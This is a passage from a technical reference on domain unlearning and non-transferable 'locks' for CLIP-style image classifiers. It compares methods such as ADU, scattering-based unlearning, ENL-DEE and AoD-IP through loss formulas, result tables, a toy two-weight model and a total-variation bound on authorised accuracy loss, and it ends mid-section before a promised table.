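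- The model may have to retain two or three domains at once, whereas these locks have one authorised domain.
- The main comparison is with a simpler way of forgetting, and not with an unlocked CLIP tuned on the retained domains.

The simpler baseline comes from work on forgetting classes. It uses the ordinary classification loss for retained domains and trains the model to give every class the same probability for forgotten ones, which should be about 1.5% per class on Office-Home.

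However, a nearly flat prediction can still be correct. If "dog" gets 1.6% and every other class slightly less, the model's answer is "dog". This may be one reason the baseline forgets so little. After training to forget one Office-Home domain, it still classified 60% of that domain's pictures correctly.

### Separating domains and adapting to each picture

In Tokyo University of Science's *Approximate Domain Unlearning* (2025), Kawamura and colleagues argue that CLIP's strength at recognising objects in any style makes it hard to select one domain and forget only that, because the domains overlap in CLIP's features.

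The team therefore added a domain disentangling loss. A small extra classifier tries to name each picture's domain from its features, and training changes the features to make this easier. The loss also rewards a larger maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between domains, the measure that NTL uses. In simplified notation, the full method minimises

$$\text{CE}(p_r, y_r) + \text{CE}(p_f, \text{uniform}) + 30\,\text{CE}(q, d) - 10\,\text{MMD}^2$$

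CE is cross-entropy, p_r and p_f are the predicted class probabilities for retained and forgotten pictures, y_r is the true class, q is the extra classifier's prediction, and d is the true domain. The first two terms are the plain baseline.

The other addition gives each picture its own prompts. Domains are often mixed, and Office-Home's Art domain includes pictures that look like photographs, clip art or sketches. The method works inside the image encoder, which cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector:

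1. Add eight learned prompt vectors to the patch vectors in the encoder's first nine layers.
2. At an intermediate layer, compare each prompt vector with every patch of the current picture.
3. Form new prompt vectors from the patches, giving more weight to those that match best.
4. Pass the new vectors on to the later layers, where they influence the final image vector.

CLIP's weights stay frozen, as they do in IP-CLIP, but here freezing them does not protect the features of retained pictures. IP-CLIP changes only the text vectors, whereas this method always uses the sentence "a photo of a [class]" and changes the image vector.

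### What forgetting one domain cost

The table gives the average results for forgetting one domain. Forgotten-domain error is the share of pictures from the forgotten domain that the model gets wrong, or 100% minus residual accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Retained accuracy | Forgotten-domain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Plain baseline | 79.96% | 39.88% |
| Office-Home | Full method | 77.93% | 64.34% |
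| Mini-DomainNet | Plain baseline | 85.15% | 49.40% |
| Mini-DomainNet | Full method | 78.32% | 73.06% |
| DomainNet | Plain baseline | 55.69% | 29.36% |
| DomainNet | Full method | 58.86% | 77.23% |
| ImageNet photographs and sketches | Plain baseline | 61.23% | 96.43% |
| ImageNet photographs and sketches | Full method | 64.13% | 96.73% |

On Office-Home and Mini-DomainNet, the full method's forgotten-domain error was about 24 points higher than the baseline's, but its retained accuracy was lower, by 2.0 points on Office-Home and 6.8 on Mini-DomainNet. On the other two benchmarks, the full method did better on both measures, so stronger forgetting does not always lower retained accuracy. With SigLIP, another vision-language model, the full method raised forgotten-domain error on ImageNet from 41.2% to 98.7% but lowered retained accuracy from 60.3% to 48.4%.

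The plain baseline is a lenient comparison because it has already lost accuracy by learning to forget. Kawamura and colleagues also trained a version on Office-Home's retained domains alone, with no forgetting, which is the paper's closest match to an unlocked baseline. It reached 86.22%. Compared with that version, the full method lost 8.3 points of accuracy in the retained domains, four times the gap in the table, and 47.4 points in the forgotten domain.

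The same model's 77.93% is a gain over the original CLIP, which averaged about 74% over the four Office-Home domains. Few-shot training improved accuracy on the retained domains, and forgetting reversed part of that improvement. Which comparison matters depends on whether the owner would otherwise have released CLIP as it was or tuned it first.

Results for forgetting a single domain varied considerably. Forgetting Mini-DomainNet's sketches reduced accuracy on them from 72.5% to 20.6% and lowered accuracy on the other three domains by between 0.5 and 1.6 points relative to the original CLIP. Office-Home's photographs were much harder to forget. Accuracy on them fell only from 81.3% to 55.5%, while accuracy on art fell from 74.3% to 68.3%. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that photographs are harder to forget because CLIP learned mostly from them.

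They also tried a rough version of the driving example, using seven vehicle classes from Mini-DomainNet. The full method classified 84.4% of real vehicles correctly, compared with 82.5% for the baseline, and recognised fewer drawn vehicles. It still recognised 22.4% of vehicles in clip art and 21.4% of those in paintings, which is too many for a system whose safety depends on ignoring them.

### Forgetting more domains

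Retained accuracy on Office-Home fell further as the number of forgotten domains rose.

| Domains forgotten | Retained accuracy, no forgetting | Retained accuracy, plain baseline | Retained accuracy, full method | Forgotten-domain error, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86.22% | 79.96% | 77.93% | 64.34% |
| Two | 86.60% | 80.23% | 75.61% | 71.89% |
| Three | 86.20% | 80.96% | 72.15% | 80.77% |

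The rows average over different sets of domains. The top row covers four models that each retain three domains, the middle row six models that retain two, and the bottom row four models that retain one. The share of training pictures from retained domains also falls, from three-quarters to one-quarter. Either change could lower retained accuracy even if retaining and forgetting did not conflict. But both changes also apply to the two comparison columns, which stay almost level, so the decline probably comes from what the full method adds.

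The ablations on Office-Home, with one domain forgotten, show which additions cost the most.

| Version | Retained accuracy | Forgotten-domain error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 79.96% | 39.88% |
| With per-image prompts | 83.55% | 44.05% |
| With per-image prompts and domain classifier | 82.97% | 53.62% |
| With per-image prompts and MMD | 82.41% | 59.47% |
| With disentangling loss, no per-image prompts | 74.51% | 51.72% |
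| Full method | 77.93% | 64.34% |

Per-image prompts improved both forgetting and retained accuracy, much as adding the projector helped IP-CLIP. Adding the MMD term then raised forgetting by 15.4 points and lowered retained accuracy by 1.1. Adding the domain classifier as well raised forgetting by only 4.9 more points and lowered retained accuracy by another 4.5. An owner who cared mainly about the retained domains would probably leave the classifier out.

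That advice may not hold when the model has to forget more domains. With three domains forgotten, adding the MMD term alone reduced the error on those domains from 63.3% to 57.1%, and only combining it with the classifier raised the error, to 80.8%.

### How much CLIP's domains overlap

Both groups' explanations centre on domain entanglement, the overlap between domains, and both tried to measure it. In the experiment where CLIP was trained to forget Office-Home's art domain, Kawamura and colleagues tested how often a classifier could identify a picture's domain from its features. Its accuracy was 25.80% before unlearning, 31.06% after training with the plain baseline and 79.43% after the full method. Random guessing among the four domains would give 25%.

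CLIP's features probably contain more usable information about domain than the near-chance 25.80% suggests. AoD-IP's small projectors work from a frozen CLIP's features, and its models reject about nine in ten unauthorised Office-Home pictures. The paper doesn't explain how the classifier was trained for the "before" measurement, and an untrained classifier would also score about 25%. The rise to 79.43% is more informative, although the full method trains the features for exactly this test.

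Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, measured the overlap between domains without a classifier. At each layer of the image encoder, they found the main directions of the features from the forgotten domain and from the retained domains, then calculated the cosines of the angles between the two sets. A mean cosine of 1 would mean that the two sets of features share the same main directions, and 0 that their main directions are at right angles. The overlap was very high at nearly every layer, so no layer was an obvious place to separate the forgotten domain from the rest.

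The overlap was greater in Mini-DomainNet than in PACS, a smaller collection with seven classes in four strongly contrasting styles. SEMU, an older unlearning method that needs separate directions, worked to some extent on PACS but did badly on Mini-DomainNet, which is consistent with the greater overlap there.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, and even desirable, because photographs and sketches of the same classes should share the directions that distinguish a dog from a car. Two domains can also share their main directions but occupy different positions along them, and a classifier could then easily tell them apart. The measurement is therefore good evidence that domains share much of CLIP's internal representation, but weaker evidence that they can't be separated.

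In *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP*, Mishra, Nayak and colleagues (2025) edit CLIP only for pictures from named domains and use the original weights for all others. In one test, they made the model forget 20 classes in clip art. Accuracy on those classes fell from 96.0% to 4.5% there and stayed at 72.0% in infographics. However, someone has to tell the model which domain each picture comes from, so a user could get round the edit by naming the wrong domain.

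### Testing on classes absent from training

ADU trains and tests on the same classes. Udupa and colleagues object that a model could pass this test by forgetting only sketches of those classes, such as dogs and cars, while still recognising sketches of anything else. A car maker, for example, could not collect drawings of everything that might appear on a billboard. Udupa and colleagues instead train on a quarter, half or three-quarters of the classes and test on all of them.

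They argue that ADU's method should do especially badly here, because it separates domains by their average features. With few classes in training, the estimated difference between the domains is roughly

$$\Delta \propto \mu_{f,\text{seen}} - \mu_{r,\text{seen}}$$

where the two μ terms are the mean features of the forgotten and retained pictures in the seen classes. Drawing a mug may change its features differently from drawing a bicycle, so a difference estimated from those two classes need not suit lamps.

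Suppose training adds such a shift to every image vector. Ignoring changes in the vector's length, each class's score changes by an amount that depends on the class's text vector and not on the picture. A photo of a lamp might score 0.30 for "lamp" and 0.28 for "vase" before the shift. If the shift changes these scores by −0.02 and +0.01, the model answers "vase". Training would correct such a mistake for mugs and bicycles but not for lamps, because the training data contains no lamps.

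This account of how forgetting could damage retained pictures is plausible but unproven, although Udupa and colleagues treat it as a proof. ADU's prompts depend on each picture and act through many layers, so they may not move every image vector by the same amount. The paper reports no measurement of this displacement.

### Changing only some of the weights

Their own method changes the image encoder's weights, which is risky. When Kawamura and colleagues trained CLIP's weights along with the prompts, retained accuracy collapsed to 2.0%. Udupa and colleagues therefore restrict training to weights that matter more for the forgotten domain than for the retained ones. They judge this by Fisher information, which here is the average squared gradient, a measure of how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the weight:

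$$\rho_i = \frac{F_f(i) - F_r(i)}{F_f(i) + F_r(i)}$$

F_f(i) and F_r(i) are the Fisher information of weight i on forgotten and retained pictures. For example, ρ is 0.5 for a weight that scores 3 on sketches (forgotten) and 1 on photographs (retained), and 0 for a weight that scores the same on both. Training may change only weights with ρ above 0.3, whose score on the forgotten domain is at least 1.86 times their score on the retained pictures. These weights can still matter for photographs, so the mask limits the damage but may not prevent it entirely.

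Within the mask, training lowers the error on retained pictures and raises it on forgotten ones. Udupa and colleagues found that this alone tended to push seen classes just far enough to be misclassified and leave the rest of the domain intact. They added a scattering loss with two terms:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[s(z_r, z_r^{+}) - s(z_r, z_f)\right]\right)$$

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\max_{y_r \neq y_f} s(z_f, z_r) - m\right]\right)$$

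Here s is cosine similarity, z_r and z_f are the features of a retained and a forgotten picture, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β and m are constants. In the upper term, z_r⁺ comes from another retained picture of the same class, and z_f comes from a forgotten picture of that class. This term keeps a photographed dog closer to other photographed dogs than to sketched ones. The lower term pulls a sketched dog towards the photograph of a different class that it already resembles most, perhaps a horse. Sketches of one class can end up near photographs of many other classes, so the domain scatters instead of moving away as a block.

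### Results with some classes missing

Udupa and colleagues compared the scattering method with ADU and with a version with the mask but no scattering loss. All three used eight pictures per class and forgot one domain at a time. Each cell gives retained accuracy first, then accuracy in the forgotten domain.

| Benchmark | Method | 25% of classes seen | 50% seen | 75% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
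| Office-Home | ADU | 27.6% / 22.0% | 49.2% / 28.3% | 68.0% / 33.6% | 80.4% / 36.4% |
| Office-Home | Mask only | 65.7% / 59.5% | 67.9% / 51.6% | 71.9% / 37.0% | 77.9% / 31.3% |
| Office-Home | Scattering | 63.2% / 53.3% | 68.3% / 39.3% | 68.7% / 24.9% | 75.5% / 24.6% |
| Mini-DomainNet | ADU | 24.5% / 14.6% | 49.3% / 19.7% | 67.3% / 23.4% | 81.5% / 27.9% |
| Mini-DomainNet | Mask only | 77.7% / 55.6% | 77.1% / 28.0% | 77.2% / 20.0% | 77.8% / 18.0% |
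| Mini-DomainNet | Scattering | 75.0% / 34.0% | 75.4% / 20.1% | 76.0% / 14.6% | 76.8% / 14.4% |

With all classes in training, ADU's results are close to those in the original paper, so the rerun looks fair. Its results are much worse when classes are missing. On Mini-DomainNet, ADU's retained accuracy drops from 81.5% to 24.5% when training covers only a quarter of the classes. Scattering loses less than two points with the same reduction in classes.

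ADU's retained accuracy closely follows the share of classes seen in training, at 24.5% with a quarter of them and 49.3% with half. A model that classifies seen classes well and almost never predicts unseen ones would score about the same. A misplaced shift could cause this behaviour, but so could eight-shot training in which the right answer is always a seen class. The paper reports accuracy for seen and unseen classes together, so its results don't show which explanation is right. The same pattern makes ADU's low accuracy in the forgotten domain misleading, because failing on sketched lamps isn't evidence of forgetting sketches if the model can't recognise photographed lamps either.

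Scattering also does worse when classes are missing from training, mainly in that it forgets less. Trained on a quarter of Office-Home's classes, it still recognised 53.3% of the pictures it was meant to forget. On PACS, where a quarter is about two classes, the figure was 76.1%.

When every class was available, ADU retained the most and scattering forgot the most on both benchmarks in the table. On PACS, scattering did best on both measures, though the mask-only version retained almost exactly as much. On Mini-DomainNet, scattering lowered accuracy in the forgotten domain by 13.4 points more than ADU did, but its retained accuracy was 4.6 points lower. Most of that difference came from editing weights under the mask. The scattering loss itself lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in the forgotten domain and 0.9 in the retained ones.

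A separate test used ImageNet photographs, which none of the models had been trained to forget. The original CLIP scored 63.4%. After forgetting clip art, paintings or sketches from Mini-DomainNet, the scattering models scored 57.3%, 49.3% and 48.8% respectively, and the ADU models scored 36.7%, 28.5% and 39.4%. Scattering reduced accuracy much less than ADU, but a loss of 6 to 15 points is still substantial for a method designed to preserve other knowledge.

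Forgetting three domains and retaining one is the setting most like a lock. On Mini-DomainNet, with all classes in training, scattering cut accuracy in the forgotten domains to 4.6%, but retained accuracy fell to 67.2%, nearly ten points lower than when it forgot only one domain. ADU left 16.8% accuracy in the forgotten domains and 77.1% in the retained one. ADU scored slightly higher, 80.0 against 78.9, on the harmonic mean of retained accuracy and forgotten-domain error, which both groups use to rank methods.

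## Why a lock can lower authorised accuracy

Forgetting a domain cost CLIP several points of accuracy on pictures it was meant to keep, and so did some of the locks. Kawamura and colleagues and Udupa and colleagues both blame features that the domains share. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. CLIP recognises a class in both domains with the same features.
2. A lock penalises correct answers in the unauthorised domain.
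3. Training removes those answers by weakening the features behind them, and the authorised domain needs those features too.

Kawamura and colleagues conclude that changing accuracy in one domain inevitably affects all the others, but the size of the effect varies between locks. On the same Office-Home domains, the mean loss in authorised accuracy ranged from 0.13 points for AoD-IP to 19.38 for H-NTL. Every lock started from CLIP, so shared features alone can't explain the difference.

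### A model with two weights

Suppose a model gives each picture of a dog a "dog" score. One weight, w, multiplies a dog-shape feature, which equals 1 in photographs and sketches alike. The other weight, v, multiplies a pencil-line feature, which equals 0 in photographs and m in sketches. The scores are then

$$\text{photograph} = w, \qquad \text{sketch} = w + mv$$

Before locking, w = 1 and v = 0, so both pictures score 1. The owner wants the photograph to stay at 1 and the sketch to fall to 0, so training minimises

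$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w + mv)^2$$

If m is above zero, a perfect solution exists at w = 1 and v = −1/m. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the objective, approaches it indirectly. The photograph has no error at the start, so only the sketch term has any effect. That term lowers both w and v, so the photograph's score always falls at first. What happens next depends on m. The table gives the photograph's score and then the sketch's, with a learning rate of 0.1.

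| Strength of the pencil-line feature (m) | After 8 steps | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 / 0.27 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

If the model has a strong feature for telling sketches from photographs, locking it lowers its accuracy on photographs only briefly. If the feature is weak, the loss lasts for thousands of training steps, and an owner who stops after 100 steps has a model that performs poorly on both sketches and photographs. If the model has no such feature, the loss is permanent.

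Freezing w would keep the photograph's score at 1 throughout, but the lock would form more slowly because only v could change. At m = 0.1, the sketch would still score 0.90 after 100 steps.

A lower score for the correct class doesn't always reduce accuracy. If "dog" scores 0.71 and "cat" scores 0.4, the model still classifies a photo of a dog correctly. With more classes, another class is more likely to score close to the correct one, which may partly explain why large benchmarks show bigger losses. In tests by Hong and colleagues, NTL, CUTI-Domain, H-NTL and CUPI-Domain lost between 0.2 and 2.1 points of authorised accuracy on digits, which have ten classes, and between 12.3 and 44.9 points on DomainNet, which has 345. DomainNet is also much harder in other ways, so the number of classes is only one possible explanation.

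### Whether the domains share features

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of domains. A model trained almost entirely on photographs classified 19.5% of test sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%.

They then looked for shared features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into more interpretable parts. In models trained on a larger set of photographs, adding the other styles increased the overlap between the most important features for the same class in different domains. The increase was 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. Better recognition across domains therefore came with more shared features, which must be true for the argument to hold. This agrees with Udupa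 and colleagues' finding that domains have similar main directions inside CLIP.

Quick doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes scored 50.7% on doodles of those classes and 1.7% on doodles of other classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the captions were the cause, because some named the domain, so they trained another model without those names. Its final vectors for doodles were closer to those for other pictures, but its accuracy on doodles of the other classes was still only 0.7%. Its intermediate layers still processed doodles differently. The neurons and connections that mattered most for a class had a similarity score of 0.218 between doodles and other domains, compared with 0.268 among the other domains.

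A model can therefore be fairly accurate in two domains while processing them partly separately. If shared features are the main cause of authorised loss, locking doodles away from the other domains should cause some of the smallest losses. However, in an older result, NTL lost nearly all its authorised accuracy on DomainNet when quick drawings were the authorised domain. That network was not CLIP and may have shared features differently, but poor training is at least as plausible an explanation.

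### Whether locking damages the shared features

The least certain step in the argument is that a lock weakens a model's features by penalising its answers. Training can change the answers without changing the features the model uses to recognise a dog. For example, IP-CLIP changes the class sentences, and AoD-IP adds an "unauthorised" answer.

Some evidence suggests that the lock damages the model's features. Udupa and colleagues tested their scattering method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that played no part in the unlearning. The original CLIP scored 62.0%. It scored 57.5% after forgetting clip art, 52.3% after forgetting paintings and 56.2% after forgetting sketches. Accuracy fell even though a mask had restricted training to weights that mattered more for the forgotten domain. However, ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can cause similar harm, and the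 comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned without forgetting.

TransNTL, the attack that broke all five locks in Hong and colleagues' tests, provides evidence on the other side. According to them, networks locked with NTL or CUTI-Domain do much worse on authorised pictures that have been slightly altered. The attacker trains the locked model to give the same answers for altered copies of authorised pictures as it gave for the clean originals, which repairs this weakness but also undoes the lock.

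Locking probably changed how the networks used their features rather than destroying them. Otherwise, it is hard to see how the networks could recover so much without any unauthorised pictures.

### Giving each domain its own exit

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning*, blame the backbone, the main body of the network that computes features for both domains. Because the domains contain the same classes, they argue, training the backbone to succeed on one and fail on the other creates a conflict. Their lock, ENL-DEE, tries to avoid it by sending the two domains through different classifiers:

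1. Freeze a trained backbone and attach small classifiers, called exits, at several depths.
2. Let each exit predict a class, and use the uncertainty of these predictions to decide which exit answers.
3. Train the last exit to classify authorised pictures correctly and confidently, while keeping the early exits uncertain about them.
4. Do the reverse for unauthorised pictures, so that they leave early with wrong answers.

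Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which reveal little about an image's class. The separation of authorised from unauthorised images worked well on PACS, where *Adaptive Bayesian Early-Exit Networks for Efficient Non-Transferable Learning* reports that 99.65% of authorised images reached the last exit and 95.70% of unauthorised ones left at the first.

The table compares ENL-DEE with Luan and colleagues' own runs of two older locks. All of them used vision transformers, a common type of image network, rather than CLIP. The Office-Home rows are means over all pairs. In the ImageNet-200 test, the unauthorised domain consisted of photographs corrupted at three levels of severity.

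| Test | Method | Authorised loss (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 authorised, STL10 unauthorised | NTL | 7.2 | 10.5% |
| CIFAR10 authorised, STL10 unauthorised | CUTI-Domain | 8.8 | 10.5% |
| CIFAR10 authorised, STL10 unauthorised | ENL-DEE | 1.1 | 11.0% |
| Office-Home | NTL | 11.7 | 7.4% |
| Office-Home | CUTI-Domain | 17.0 | 6.5% |
| Office-Home | ENL-DEE | 6.2 | 10.6% |
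| ImageNet-200 | NTL | 39.4 | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | CUTI-Domain | 35.9 | 1.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | ENL-DEE | 4.0 | 1.4% |

The problem is clearest on ImageNet-200, where a mildly corrupted photograph is almost the same picture as the clean one. This is similar to a sketch with a very weak pencil-line feature in the two-weight model. The two locks that retrained the backbone removed most of the unlocked network's 52.4% accuracy on clean photographs. ENL-DEE, a lock of about the same strength, removed only 4.0 points.

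On Office-Home, part of ENL-DEE's smaller loss of authorised accuracy comes with a weaker lock. ENL-DEE also doesn't always lose the least. When SUN09, a set of scene photographs, was the authorised data, it lost 6.9 points and NTL lost 1.5, although NTL barely locked the model.

Separate exits also didn't remove the conflict. ENL-DEE's temperature setting controls how strongly it favours its most confident exits. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 on ImageNet-200 lowered residual accuracy from 6.2% to 0.5%, but the loss in authorised accuracy grew from 2.3 to 11.1 points.

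These results are consistent with Luan and colleagues' explanation but do not test it in isolation, because ENL-DEE freezes the backbone, adds exits and uses early features together. Testing a version with a frozen backbone and a single exit would show how much the separate exits contribute.

### Three routes to a lower score

Authorised accuracy can fall for at least three reasons, and the shared-feature argument describes only one of them.

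A lock can damage the model's class features, so that it distinguishes a photographed dog from a photographed cat less well than before. In the two-weight model, this is a fall in w.

**Mistaken domain.** The model can still recognise the dog but treats the photograph as a sketch. Suppose w = 1 and v = −1, which is a perfect lock when m = 1. A photograph of a dog against white paper might have a pencil-line value of m = 0.6, which would lower its score to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 even though w is intact.

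A locked model can lose authorised accuracy by overfitting, which means learning accidental features of the authorised training pictures that don't hold for new ones. A lock may encourage this, since any accidental feature that separates authorised from unauthorised training pictures helps to lower its objective. NTL, for example, failed on recoloured digits after a perfect score on the original colours. Ordinary test accuracy can miss the problem when the test pictures share the same accidental features.

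A locked model can wrongly reject more authorised pictures without becoming less accurate on them. AoD-IP measures these rejections directly through R_a, the share of authorised pictures that the model accepts. In two of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the authorised domain was Office-Home's art. The model wrongly rejected 1.0% of the art when the unauthorised domain was product images and 8.5% when it was real-world photographs. Accuracy on the art was 86.3% both times, slightly above the unlocked baseline's 85.5%.

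On watermarked clip art, AoD-IP lost about 17 points of accuracy while accepting nearly every picture, so mistaken rejection can't be the cause. H-NTL's large losses are harder to attribute to a cause, because it has no rejection output and could also have copied its helper network's errors.

Three measurements, each made on both the locked model and its unlocked baseline, would separate the routes:

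- **Training gap:** compare accuracy on the authorised training pictures with accuracy on new authorised pictures.
- **New final classifier:** freeze the features, train a fresh classifier on new labelled pictures from the authorised domain, and test it on others.
- **Domain of the errors:** train a detector to tell the domains apart from the model's features, and check whether the lock's extra mistakes fall on authorised pictures that the detector assigns to the unauthorised domain.

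| Main cause of the loss | Training gap | New final classifier | Domain of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged class features | Little change | Accuracy stays low | No strong pattern |
| Mistaken domain | Little change | Accuracy mostly recovers | Mostly assigned to the unauthorised domain |
| Overfitting | Wider than the baseline's | Recovers if only the old classifier overfitted | No strong pattern |

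IP-CLIP and AoD-IP freeze the image encoder, so the new-classifier test on CLIP's image vectors would show no damage. A researcher would also need to check whether the text vectors for "dog" and "cat" had moved closer together.

### How much loss is unavoidable

Some pairs of domains may be so alike that every lock must fail. The limit below uses standard facts about probability, but applying it to locks is this reference's own reasoning.

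Treat each domain as a probability distribution over pictures, P_a for authorised and P_u for unauthorised, and assume that every picture has one correct class. The total variation distance between the domains is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to the same set of pictures:

$$d = \max_{A}\,\left|P_a(A) - P_u(A)\right|$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pictures in common. At 0.5, they share half of their probability.

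Now take any classifier and let c(x) be 1 if it classifies picture x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Its accuracy in a domain is the average of c(x) there, which is the probability of the set of pictures that it gets right. That set is one of the sets A in the definition, so

$$\text{accuracy}_a - \text{accuracy}_u \le d$$

The same holds for a classifier that answers partly at random, where c(x) is its chance of being right and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.5, a model with 85% authorised accuracy must have at least 85 − 50 = 35% unauthorised accuracy, however its owner trains it. At a distance of 0.99, 85 − 99 is negative, so the limit does not restrict how low unauthorised accuracy can be.

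A large distance d also means that a good lock exists. A lock could first classify each picture by domain, then pass those it classifies as authorised to the unlocked model and reject the rest. Its authorised loss is at most the share of authorised pictures that it rejects, and its residual accuracy is at most the share of unauthorised pictures that it accepts. For the best possible classifier, those two shares add up to 1 − d. At a distance of 0.99, such a lock could therefore keep the sum of authorised loss and residual accuracy to at most one percentage point.

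Domains can be far apart in this sense even when an unlocked model classifies both accurately. CLIP tuned on Office-31's DSLR images scored 98.8% on Webcam images. After Wang and colleagues locked a model with AoD-IP, it scored 97.2% on DSLR and 0.0% on Webcam. This gap implies a distance of roughly 0.97 or more, subject to error from the small test sets.

Passing pictures through a fixed encoder can shrink this distance but cannot increase it. Any set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of pictures, so a difference between the domains' features is also a difference between their pictures. Pictures can differ without their features differing, however, because the encoder may give two different pictures the same vector. If an encoder recorded only the shape of a dog, photographs and sketches of the same dogs would have a feature distance of 0, and no classifier using only those features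 could be accurate on one and fail on the other. This is the two-weight model with m = 0.

Each layer of an encoder computes its output from the layer before, so the distance can also shrink with depth. A lock that uses only CLIP's final vector may therefore have less information than one that also uses earlier layers. Wang and colleagues' IP-CLIP has a projector that uses features from several layers, and AoD-IP does the same. Kempf and colleagues' doodle model illustrates the possible benefit, since its earlier layers still separated doodles from other pictures even though their final vectors had moved closer together.

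For visually distinct domains, then, a lock need not lower authorised accuracy. Any loss comes from the features, the data and the training. The limit shows that a good lock exists, but not how to find it. An owner with a few thousand training pictures might not find it, and one with no sketches has to guess the boundary between photographs and sketches.

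## How the trade-off changes with the pair of domains

A good lock exists for any two domains that share few pictures, but training comes much closer to it for some pairs than for others. Wang and colleagues published results for all seven locks on every pair of domains in the three CLIP benchmarks, which gives 30 tasks per lock, counting each direction separately. Residual accuracy varies widely between tasks, even for a single lock.

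### Photographs, art and product images

When Office-Home's real-world photographs are the authorised domain, AoD-IP leaves 16.8% accuracy on art and 14.7% on product images, but only 3.9% on clip art. This is roughly the order one would expect from how the images look. Product images are also photographs, mostly of objects on plain backgrounds, and some pictures in the Art domain look like photographs, while clip art rarely does.

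The next table gives residual accuracy for each Office-Home pair, averaged over its two directions.

| Pair | NTL | CUTI-Domain | CUPI-Domain | H-NTL | SOPHON | IP-CLIP | AoD-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and Real-World | 84.7% | 39.2% | 36.4% | 29.4% | 57.8% | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Product and Real-World | 69.2% | 29.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 59.9% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Art and Product | 48.8% | 18.8% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
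| Clipart and Real-World | 19.4% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 23.0% | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| Art and Clipart | 21.1% | 16.3% | 14.0% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 12.3% | 3.9% |
| Clipart and Product | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 5.5% | 19.7% | 6.9% | 3.8% |

All seven locks did worst at separating real-world photographs from art and from product images. Because the locks work in such different ways, the cause probably lies in the images. In the IP-CLIP supplement, Wang and colleagues also tested NTL and CUTI-Domain on an older kind of network (convolutional, with no text encoder). For each lock, the four highest residual accuracies on Office-Home again came from these two pairs of domains, in both directions.

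Wang and colleagues did not measure similarity, so it is judged only by eye here. It is a weaker predictor on Mini-DomainNet, where AoD-IP's averages range only from 10.2% for paintings and sketches to 16.5% for clip art and sketches. Photographs and sketches, which look very different, had the lowest average for four of the seven locks.

The DSLR and Webcam domains in Office-31 are a clear exception. Both consist of photographs, yet AoD-IP leaves at most 1.3% accuracy on the unauthorised domain, whichever of the two is authorised. The two cameras probably produce consistent differences in sharpness, colour and noise, which a lock can use even when the pictures show similar objects.

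### Locks that work in only one direction

NTL cut accuracy on Webcam images from 98.8% to 8.8% when DSLR was authorised. When Webcam was authorised instead, it cut accuracy on DSLR images only from 92.5% to 91.3%. IP-CLIP reduced DSLR accuracy to 2.5% in the same task with no loss of authorised accuracy, and none of the other five locks left it above 3.1%, so the pair itself did not prevent locking. The total variation distance between two domains is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference between NTL's two results.

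NTL failed in six of the 30 tasks. In one of them, with Mini-DomainNet's sketches authorised, accuracy on clip art fell only from 84.3% to 83.0%. The table shows all six, and its last column gives NTL's results on the convolutional network before and after locking.

| Authorised | Unauthorised | Unlocked CLIP | NTL on CLIP | NTL on CLIP, roles swapped | IP-CLIP | NTL on the older network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
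| Webcam | DSLR | 92.5% | 91.3% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 93.8% to 4.7% |
| Art | Product | 89.8% | 86.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 64.9% to 2.6% |
| Art | Real-World | 88.5% | 88.5% | 80.8% | 34.5% | 72.2% to 68.0% |
| Product | Real-World | 87.5% | 85.8% | 52.5% | 25.8% | 72.7% to 29.7% |
| Real-World | Art | 83.0% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 30.3% | 63.8% to 26.6% |
| Sketch | Clipart | 84.3% | 83.0% | 42.1% | 23.2% | 52.5% to 13.7% |

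On CLIP, NTL lowered unauthorised accuracy by less than four points in the six tasks where it failed and by more than 28 points in the other 24. This gap suggests that training either gets started or doesn't. That could happen because NTL's objective barely rewards the first steps towards a lock when the two domains have similar features.

If that is right, chance differences early in training could determine whether a lock forms. Repeating each task with several random starting points would test this, but Wang and colleagues report only one figure per task. On the older network, NTL lowered accuracy by at least 37 points in five of the six tasks, which is some evidence that most of these failures do not come from the pair of domains alone. Only the lock that authorised art and excluded photographs failed almost completely on both networks.

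### Training on one pair and using another

AoD-IP's residual accuracy for the same two domains also varied with how the owner trained the model. For each pair, Wang and colleagues report the mean of several models. On Office-Home they average three, one trained on that pair and two trained with another domain authorised and then switched to that pair with a credential.

When photographs were authorised and art was excluded, the model trained on that pair was the least effective of the three at suppressing accuracy on art. Its accuracy on art was 24.3%, compared with 14.5% and 11.5% for the switched models.

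The next table compares direct training with training with clip art authorised and switching later. It covers the two hardest pairs, in both directions. Each cell gives authorised accuracy, then residual accuracy.

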